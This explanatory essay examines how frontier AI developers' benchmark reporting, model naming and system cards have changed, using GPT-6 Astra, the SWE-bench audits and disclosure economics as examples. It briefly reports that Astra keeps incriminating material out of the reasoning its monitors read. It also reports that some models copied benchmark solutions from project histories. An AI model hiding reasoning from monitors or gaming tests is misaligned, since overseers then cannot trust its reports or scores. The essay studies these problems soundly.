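# How to interpret changes in frontier AI developers' benchmark reporting, model naming and documentation

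## What do AI developers publish when they release a model, and why is it hard to read?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They mostly sell access to their models over the internet and keep the models on their own machines. Customers can query a model but cannot inspect its training data, find out its size or watch the company test it. The public relies on what the company chooses to publish for this information.

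The information AI developers publish about their models has changed a good deal in a few years, and observers disagree about why. Some think developers have become deliberately vague because clear information would hurt them. Others think models improve too quickly for anyone to keep the tests, names and documentation in order.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it gave outsiders a name, a system card, and a release post with tables of scores. GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced it at the top of OpenAI's range (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates that launch to 17 November), but the September release is a good example because it drew unusually close scrutiny.

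OpenAI's release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, is part advertisement and part test report, with customer testimonials alongside nine tables of results. The tables have 40 rows in total, with a column each for Astra, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models from Anthropic and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the 240 cells, 91 contain a dash instead of a result. Only Astra's column has no gaps, while Gemini's has 32. Astra does not lead on every test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, OpenAI reports 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

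Much of the information needed to understand the tables is in the notes beneath them. Each score is the model's best at any level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does to produce an answer. OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment or through its programming interface, and it warns that ChatGPT may behave slightly differently. On two of the tests, the scores listed for Claude Fable come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards.

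Software developers call the model with the identifier "gpt-6-astra", and subscribers on the more expensive plans also get something called GPT-6 Astra Pro. The same name can also refer to different versions of a model. OpenAI explains in a footnote that "GPT-5.6 Sol" in its tables means the version in its programming interface and work products, and that the Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is slightly different.

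A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the developer's longer document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a seven-point safety overview. One point is an unwelcome finding that Astra is better than Sol at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors rely on. Including this near the top suggests that OpenAI was not intent on concealment. But the card covers data and training in only three short paragraphs of general description, and it doesn't give the model's size or list its data sources. OpenAI has also revised the card since publishing it, logging six changes by 29 September, including an appendix for two further models.

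### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. For example, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. All six models in the Astra tables score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them, and a one-point lead gives a buyer almost no information.

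Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score much as a leaked exam paper would inflate a student's. For example, OpenAI left a benchmark called BIG-bench out of the results in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) after finding that parts of it had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training data.

The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around a model during a test: the prompts, the tools, the memory, the number of attempts and the scoring code. It can have a very large effect on scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of play grew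 too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, replied that one standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both sides have a point, because the standard set-up compares models under equal conditions, while OpenAI's tests how well a model does in the product that people buy. Astra later scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features.

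A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and a single product name can cover several snapshots. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan showed how this can mislead readers. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with "GPT-4" using scores from gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 snapshot. By then OpenAI was selling newer snapshots, including GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan could find scores for both. Chan did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith; the scores it used were those OpenAI had published when it released GPT-4.

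A self-reported score is one the developer measured and published itself, such as the 57.9% that OpenAI gives Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark. (On launch day, Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reported 57.7%.) An independent score comes from another body, which publishes it whether or not it is favorable. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests many companies' models, gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index at launch. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that this was level with Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI included the index in its own release post, so one table can contain both kinds of score. Independent scores can also change. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now lists the same model at 57, on a newer version of the index.

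### Where the documents came from

The model card was originally much shorter. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, written for a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They had in mind systems such as face recognition, where researchers had found serious errors only after companies had put the software to use. Those errors affected darker-skinned women most. The proposed card had nine sections, which covered details including the model's version, intended use, training data and known caveats. It would report test results separately for different groups of people, so that a buyer could see which groups the model failed for. They argued that users could compare models if everyone filled in the same form.

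In this founding proposal, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that companies need not reveal proprietary training techniques, and accepted that describing the training data might be impossible in practice. Developers also don't always fill in the whole card. *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating model cards automatically, cites a large survey of model cards from 2024 in which the evaluation and limitations sections were often missing or incomplete.

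The GPT-4 report of March 2023 set the format that model reports now follow. Its 98 pages contain exam results (GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, scoring around the top tenth of test takers), benchmark tables with notes on contamination, a frank section on limitations and an attached system card. In the second section, OpenAI said it would give no details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, data or training method. It cited competition and safety as reasons, and promised to share more with outside parties who could advise on whether to publish.

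Critics immediately objected to the secrecy of the GPT-4 report. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI wrote that OpenAI was no longer open. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the reasons for withholding the details were "self evident", in an interview quoted by downes.ca. A later survey, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), credits the report with setting a precedent by presenting benchmarks, safety disclosures and limitations together. Both the criticism and the praise are fair, because OpenAI described what GPT-4 could do at greater length than was usual but did not disclose how it had made the model.

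### Two readings of the same record

Strategic vagueness means withholding, blurring or rearranging information because clear information would hurt the developer. Developers have a motive to do this because customers use published scores to decide which company leads and whose model to buy. Chan gives an example from 2024, when OpenAI advertised a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. OpenAI had let the model reason step by step, but compared its score with rivals' scores obtained without that help. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o but did not mention the mismatch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted by TNW, looked in Astra's system card for the method behind OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, which measures how often a model makes things up. They found hardly any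 description of it, and not even the number of test items. OpenAI could easily have included that number, so its absence is some evidence of strategic vagueness.

The rapid-progress explanation holds that reporting changes because models improve too quickly for developers to keep tests, names and documents stable. The Astra card also has evidence for this explanation. OpenAI dropped two older tests of resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads, because recent models had saturated them. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) complain that nobody can compare different companies' releases, but they accept that developers often introduce new tests because the old ones no longer capture the abilities or risks that matter. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI similarly defended scores that change around a launch, saying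 that the model version, the harness and the grading may all still be changing in the final hours.

One benchmark from the Astra post shows how both readings can hold at once. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Older flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a fresh edition from flaws of the preceding three months. This is good practice, and it fits the rapid-progress explanation. The table lists Astra at 39.0% on the fresh edition and Sol at 5.5%. OpenAI explains only in a footnote that a cap on the number of turns lowered Sol's score, and that Sol reached 11.5% in a run with fewer limits. OpenAI had an honest reason to change the test, but it also displayed the result in the way that made the new model look best, so the reason for the change and the display of the result have to be judged separately.

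### Other causes

Some material is dangerous to publish. OpenAI says that Astra can find unknown security flaws and devise attacks on well-protected systems, and a full account of such tests would help attackers. Before the launch, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would initially have access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. The published scores therefore come from a model without its safeguards, while the public uses a version that refuses the same tasks.

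Testing also costs money. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve configurations of one model, which cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each to test, or roughly $358,000 in total. OpenAI can easily afford that, but the cost may determine whether a university group or small foundation can produce an independent score.

Developers openly cite trade secrets as a reason for withholding details, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. This fits the definition of strategic vagueness, since disclosure would help competitors, but a firm that protects its methods is not necessarily hiding a weak model. Developers also choose which results to feature to suit their customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* leads with slides, spreadsheets, legal assignments and the cost per task because the company is selling to offices.

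Legal advice is the hardest cause for outsiders to see. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that much of a system card has to be there in case something goes wrong, which may help to explain the length of these documents. He also noticed that on launch day OpenAI softened a passage about AI systems improving themselves, from something that is coming to something that might happen. That edit may have come from a lawyer, a researcher who thought the first wording too strong, or someone in public relations, and outsiders can't tell which from the published text.

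### Less, incomparable, or false

Complaints about model releases often conflate three claims: that a developer publishes less, that it publishes information nobody can compare, and that it publishes false information. Each claim needs different evidence.

Readers can check whether a developer publishes less than it used to by comparing its old and new documents. The answer depends on the subject. The 22 model and system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected total about 476,000 words, but the silence on training data that began with GPT-4 has continued, although leaving this information out doesn't make the documents untrue.

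A developer can publish many correct scores that are not comparable. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks. IBTimes UK reported that Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model was used, and the two models ran at different effort settings. Both scores may be correct, but the 5.5-point gap is much harder to interpret, and knowing the test conditions would help a reader more than seeing additional scores.

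The most serious accusation against a developer is that its published results are false, and proving this usually requires someone to repeat the test or speak from inside the company. In 2025 critics accused Meta of publishing results for its Llama 4 model that came from an internal version instead of the released one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had fudged the results, according to TNW. Chan, writing in 2024, thought that outright fraud was rare and that specific benchmark claims were almost always correct, even when the headlines above them were misleading. False results can also be honest mistakes. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had configured the test wrongly, and it recorded the correction in the system card's change log.

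## How have the benchmarks that developers report changed?

AI researchers once compared models mainly through peer-reviewed papers. They now rely largely on release posts, where each developer picks the benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogues the benchmarks cited in announcements of 139 model releases from the whole of 2025. The releases came from 11 developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The developers cited 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. In 27 releases, the developer cited no benchmarks.

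Even the most popular benchmarks were missing from most announcements. Developers cited AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, in 46.8% of announcements, more than any other benchmark. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two announcements picked at random would both include an AIME 2025 score only a little over one time in five.

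These figures overstate the difficulty for someone who only wants to compare the leading commercial models. The sample includes models that produce images, audio and video as well as text, and video benchmarks aren't relevant to a coding model. Of the 139 models, 104 have downloadable weights, and their developers cite a wider variety of tests. Among the 35 closed models, 23.7% of the benchmarks appeared in only one release, compared with 39.3% among models with downloadable weights.

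Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems that its creators call a test of coding ability, but developers presented it as a coding test in only 53.7% of cases. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, Alibaba has listed it under "text", and xAI moved it from coding to "cost-efficient intelligence". Some of these differences are harmless, because programming problems require reasoning. But someone who compares two models' "reasoning" scores may be comparing one model's results on a programming test with the other's on science questions.

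Companies are also writing more of the tests. Overall, company researchers made up 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors and academics 39.0%, but for benchmarks published in 2025 the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and used on its own models. OpenAI cited ten of its own. A developer that writes its own test can choose tasks that suit its model, but it may also be the only organisation with early access to a model good enough to show that the old test is too easy.

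### From exam questions to agents

An agentic benchmark tests whether a model can carry out a multi-step task using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Baack and colleagues found that developers cited these tests increasingly often during 2025, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge tests became less prominent. The benchmarks' publication dates follow the same pattern. All 12 benchmarks for strategic planning, one of the agentic categories, were published in 2025. The number of new mathematics benchmarks fell from 14 in 2024 to eight in 2025, and the number of new coding benchmarks fell from nine to seven.

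Developers had only a few weeks to cite a benchmark published in late 2025, so the count for that year is bound to be low in every category. The falls are therefore weaker evidence than the rise in planning tests, which happened despite the undercount.

Baack and colleagues studied a single year of data, which can't establish a long trend, and they don't claim one. They also left out system cards, an omission that matters most for safety. None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias, resistance to prompt injection or similar problems, but developers usually put those results in the system card, so the finding is evidence of what companies advertise and says very little about what they test. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories and the other two reviewed the assignments, which is a weaker check than independent labelling.

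Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in release posts now work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measuring instruments. Their data support the claim that the benchmarks aren't standard, but don't show why a developer chose a particular test. A company whose product has changed from a chatbot into an agent would need different tests even if it had no interest in shaping a narrative.

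MMLU, which OpenAI used to advertise GPT-4o in 2024, is a good example of a benchmark falling out of use. In 2025 it was still the most popular benchmark among fully open-source models but ranked only 35th among closed ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) surveyed four of the world's highest-ranked models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max) in August 2026 and found no scores for any of them on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500. The Indian company Sarvam AI reported both for its largest model, which scored 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500.

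The two groups of developers therefore have few results in common. Sarvam's scores look excellent, but there are no current frontier scores to compare them with. Both groups do have results on GPQA Diamond, where Sarvam's model trails GPT-5.6 Sol by about 15 points. Agarwal and Jain caution that a gap in their tables may mean a developer didn't run the test, ran it but kept the result private, or thought it irrelevant, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

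### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

A developer can quickly change which benchmarks it features. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), published in August, summarized the model's performance with scores on six benchmarks. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* opened with a table of five benchmarks, none of which was among the original six.

The five new benchmarks all test job-like tasks. GDPval consists of work assignments from 44 occupations, such as preparing a sales presentation or a hospital schedule. OSWorld-Verified measures how well a model operates a desktop computer from screenshots. In BrowseComp, the model searches the web for obscure information. In Toolathlon, it completes tasks across several applications, and in SWE-Bench Pro, it modifies real software.

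OpenAI gives longer tables, grouped by subject, further down the GPT-5.4 post. The table below traces the six headline benchmarks from August 2025 into those tables.

| GPT-5's headline benchmark | GPT-5's score | GPT-5.4's subject tables |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 94.6% | Absent from the academic table, which has FrontierMath (47.6% on Tiers 1–3) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 74.9% | SWE-Bench Pro in its place, 57.7% |
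| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 88% | Absent from the coding table, which has Terminal-Bench 2.0 (75.1%) |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 84.2% | Only the variant MMMU Pro, 81.2% without tools |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 46.2% | Absent from the professional and academic tables |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 88.4% (GPT-5 pro) | Kept, 94.4% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |

Saturation can explain several of these changes, since GPT-5 had only 12 points left to gain on Aider Polyglot and less than six on AIME. It can't explain the omission of HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5 scored under 50%. A change of audience is a more likely reason, because OpenAI described GPT-5.4 as a model for professional work and devoted much of the post to spreadsheets, slides and documents. OpenAI has not abandoned the HealthBench family, since it was still correcting Astra's HealthBench results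 in September 2026. A missing row in a table isn't enough to show whether a developer left out a score because the model did badly.

OpenAI chooses its headline tests to suit its readers. Its *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), published the same day as the general announcement, opened with only two scores, from the coding benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Aider Polyglot.

OpenAI reported two benchmarks, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, for all three flagships: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Astra. GPQA is saturated, while Humanity's Last Exam leaves more room for improvement. However, OpenAI explains in a footnote to the GPT-5 post that some of its earlier Humanity's Last Exam results came from an older version of the exam.

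Overlooking a benchmark's version number can mislead readers in other cases too. GPT-5.4 scored 75.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A reader who took these for the same test would conclude that OpenAI's models got worse at coding in six months.

OpenAI sometimes revises an old score. It originally reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified, but raised this to 74.0% in the GPT-5.4 post, explaining that a new setting let the model see screenshots at their original resolution. The correction made GPT-5.4 look less impressive, because its score of 75.0% was now one point ahead of its predecessor's instead of about ten. In the text of the post, though, OpenAI compares GPT-5.4 with the older GPT-5.2, which scored 47.3%, and doesn't mention the one-point gap.

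### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

The most complete public account of why a developer dropped a benchmark concerns SWE-bench, a coding test from 2023. Each task comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the unfixed code, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check that the change fixes the bug and breaks nothing else.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. In August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, which contains the 500 tasks that passed. Developers adopted it widely, and by Baack and colleagues' measure it was the seventh most popular benchmark of 2025.

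OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

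The most common flaw, which affected 35.5% of the audited tasks, was hidden tests that require details missing from the task description. One task's tests require a function named `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentions that name, so a model that fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests check for work that the description didn't ask for. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the benchmark's creators described only one of them to the model but kept the tests for all three.

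The 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among those OpenAI examined, which it chose because they were the most likely to have faults. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, which is still enough to make the benchmark a poor way to compare the best models. If no model could solve those 82 tasks fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 81%.

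A model can get past that limit if it has seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required the model to guess a parameter that the task didn't mention, and its written reasoning included the software version that had introduced that parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each task, trying different prompts over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so we know that contamination affected all three companies' models but not how much it raised each model's score.

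OpenAI sells coding tools and has an interest in which coding test its customers look at, so outside confirmation is valuable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent built to inspect benchmark tasks for faults. The agent flagged both tasks described above without access to OpenAI's post or the web.

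### The replacement was broken too

OpenAI told other developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified and use SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced the benchmark as a harder successor, with more varied tasks and code that models had not yet seen. OpenAI had found some contamination in Pro, but less than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete solution. OpenAI warned that Pro was "not perfect".

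The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by an outsider on the forum LessWrong, begged developers not to switch. It described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. Many of the tests were too easy to pass. One task required the model to let people register without an email address, but both tests supplied one, so they never checked the new feature. Another task was impossible because its tests came from a version of the software that contained a bug, so correct code would fail. In a later reply, someone who had audited the whole benchmark estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

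OpenAI switched to SWE-Bench Pro, and in its GPT-5.4 post it reported scores of 57.7% for the new model, 56.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 55.6% for GPT-5.2. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also took up the benchmark. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says that CAIS reproduced OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4, so there is no reason to think OpenAI misreported them.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents with access to the code investigated them and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about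 30% of the public tasks were broken. The true figure could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

The scores should have raised suspicion. The best result had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers thought that lax tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, which leaves about 25% where the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. If a model could pass none of those fairly, the highest fair score would be around 75%. A score of 80.3% therefore suggests that models were guessing the hidden requirements or had found the answers somewhere. There is independent evidence that some had found the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied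 solutions from the projects' edit histories.

The benchmark has 731 tasks, at least 200 of them broken, and GPT-5.4's reported lead of 2.1 points over GPT-5.2 amounts to about 15 tasks. OpenAI reported the scores correctly, but they are not good evidence that GPT-5.4 was better at programming.

This episode partly supports both explanations of why reporting changes. Models improved very quickly on these tests, and OpenAI published evidence against a benchmark it had created and another it had endorsed, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of vagueness. OpenAI also correctly argues that flaws are easier to find now because AI models can do much of the checking. But the LessWrong author had used a model to find serious flaws in February, and OpenAI took about five months to reach the same conclusion. During that time it used the benchmark to sell GPT-5.4. Carelessness seems the most likely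 explanation for the delay.

Faulty tasks are common well beyond these two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues ran their auditing agent on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7%. The rate was highest for safety tests (42.2%) and medical tests (41.5%), and lowest for mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%). Agentic tests had a rate of 20.6%, which is below the average but above the rates for the mathematics and coding tests they have been displacing. Tests of professional work, which OpenAI put at the top of its GPT-5.4 post, had a rate of 38.4%. An agentic task can be faulty because its simulated computer, instructions or grading program is wrong, whereas a mathematics problem has a single answer that anyone can check.

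These percentages are estimates, since the auditing agent is imperfect. It caught 14 of the 21 faults for which Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had independently proposed fixes. Some of its other findings matched no known fault, but Wang and colleagues checked them by hand and found that a number were real. Removing the flawed tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some models' rankings.

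### Why Humanity's Last Exam survived

Developers sometimes keep citing a benchmark after outsiders report errors in it, as they did with Humanity's Last Exam. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to Baack and colleagues, it found that 29% of the official answers (plus or minus 3.7 points) directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. More than 60% of the exam's appearances in the 2025 release posts came after that review.

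Baack and colleagues infer from this, and from similar complaints about MMLU, that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. The 60% figure supports this only moderately, because the exam was new in 2025 and developers needed time to adopt it, so its citations would have come late in the year anyway. We also don't know how many citations there would have been without the review. The figure does rule out a general boycott. OpenAI cited the exam for GPT-5 within weeks of the review and has cited it for later flagships too.

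The dispute also affects less than 29% of the whole exam. Chemistry accounts for about 7% of the questions, and biology and medicine for 11%. If the reviewed questions are typical of those subjects, the disputed answers make up roughly 5% of the exam. Some of them may still be right, because published research is sometimes wrong and specialists disagree.

A 5% error rate in the questions of Humanity's Last Exam has little effect on results while scores are low. GPT-5.4 scored 39.8% without tools, so faulty questions could explain only a small share of its wrong answers. For a model scoring 93%, they could explain most of them. OpenAI had a much stronger reason to drop SWE-bench Verified, because a larger share of its tasks were faulty and the leading models were already near the highest achievable score. Humanity's Last Exam will have the same problem if scores keep rising and nobody fixes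 the questions.

A less charitable explanation is that the exam is useful in advertisements because it has a memorable name and still produces big differences between models. Both explanations predict that developers would have kept the exam through 2025. They differ on whether a developer would continue to advertise small leads on it once scores had passed 90%.

### What the published scores leave out

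To judge whether two scores are comparable, a reader needs to know how each developer ran the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how often this information is available. They compiled a database of 101,843 published results from developers, leaderboards and independent testers, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They then checked whether each result came with a few basic settings needed to repeat the test.

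At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. The maximum length of the model's answer was missing for 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, for 93.9%. For agentic tests, Reuel and colleagues also looked for the plan the agent followed and the limits on its work, such as how many steps it could take, and found neither in any case. OpenAI's footnote about the cap on Sol's turns in ExploitBench shows how much such a limit can matter, but few results have even a footnote.

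Developers disclosed less about their test settings than independent testers did. In the 180 cases where both had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark, the independent testers supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers supplied none. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the independent testers also left out most settings. A university group with no product to sell has nothing to gain by hiding a setting such as temperature, and probably didn't think to report it.

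Comparisons between testers are rare, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. Much of this is unsurprising in a collection of nearly 6,000 models, since most are obscure and nobody would pay to test them twice. More worryingly, where several organisations had published a score on exactly the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues used that threshold for every benchmark and made no allowance for chance, so differences on small tests will sometimes exceed it by luck. Differences in the harness could account for many of the rest, but this can't be checked because the settings are missing.

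Reuel and colleagues also graded the documentation of the benchmarks, using a list of 28 items such as a test's purpose, scoring method and known limitations. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the items. This number probably makes the documentation look worse than it is, because the software draws most of the descriptive items from a separate set of benchmark cards, which covers only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore has no card and scores badly even if its creators wrote a thorough paper about it. The missing test settings are better evidence of poor reporting, although some may have been published somewhere the database doesn't cover.

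Independent checks are least common for agentic benchmarks, the category where developers have been adding tests. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of agentic results, compared with 0.8% of safety results. Agentic tests cost more to run than lists of questions and have more settings to record, so the results that developers now put at the top of release posts are the hardest for outsiders to repeat.

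## Does a missing score mean that the model did badly?

A developer may leave a benchmark out of a release post because its model did badly on it, because it has no score to publish, or because it thinks its readers no longer care about the test. Many readers assume the first reason. *GardenBench* (2026), a paper that proposes a daily test of language models, describes how a provider can run many specialised benchmarks and publish only the ones that show its model's strengths.

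Economists have studied this problem since around 1980. Their theory of voluntary disclosure covers a seller who knows something about a product and can either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A buyer can use it to work out when to treat silence as bad news, and how bad the news is likely to be.

### The unravelling argument

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist who sells apples in boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may attach any true label, including a vague one such as "at least three apples", or no label at all. A sensible buyer who sees no label concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying so. By the same logic, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly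 six. Buyers assume the worst quality that fits the label, so the seller does best to reveal everything.

The same argument applies to benchmark scores. Suppose that a model's quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and that each developer has a score that measures its model's quality exactly. Buyers value a model at its published score or, if it has none, at the average quality of all models without published scores.

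At first nobody publishes, so buyers value every model at 50. Every developer with a score above 50 gains by publishing it. The remaining unpublished scores are between 0 and 50, so buyers value those models at 25. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 then gain by publishing too, and so on.

| Round | Value of a silent model | Developers that gain by publishing | Models still silent |
|---|---|---|---|
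| 1 | 50 | Those above 50 | 0 to 50 |
| 2 | 25 | Those above 25 | 0 to 25 |
| 3 | 12.5 | Those above 12.5 | 0 to 12.5 |
| 4 | 6.3 | Those above 6.3 | 0 to 6.3 |
| 7 | 0.8 | Those above 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 |

The value buyers place on a model with no published score halves each round, until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. The rounds do not need to take place, because developers and buyers can work out the end point in advance.

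Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Buyers suspect that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything.

If AI releases worked like this, a missing score would mean a terrible result, but almost no scores would be missing. In fact, even the most popular benchmark of 2025 was missing from more than half of that year's announcements, so some of the argument's assumptions must be wrong for AI.

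### When publishing has a cost

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the argument. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains that this could be the cost of producing or verifying the information, or a "proprietary" cost, such as the harm done when competitors learn from it. Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* shows that, in the model, the proprietary cost reduces the firm's value whenever the manager discloses.

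Suppose that publishing a score hurts a developer as much as a 10-point drop in its model's quality. Buyers again start by valuing models without scores at 50, so only developers with models above 60 gain by publishing. The models still without scores then average 30, so developers with models above 40 publish. The next thresholds are 30, 25 and 22.5, and later ones approach 20 without passing it.

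If that limit is T, a developer with a score of exactly T must do equally well by publishing or staying silent. Publishing gives it T − 10, and silence gives it the average of all scores from 0 to T, which is T/2. Therefore T − 10 = T/2, and T = 20. Developers publish scores above 20 and withhold scores below 20.

In this example, the threshold is always twice the cost. If the cost is 5, developers above 10 publish. If the cost reaches 50, nobody publishes, even with the best possible model.

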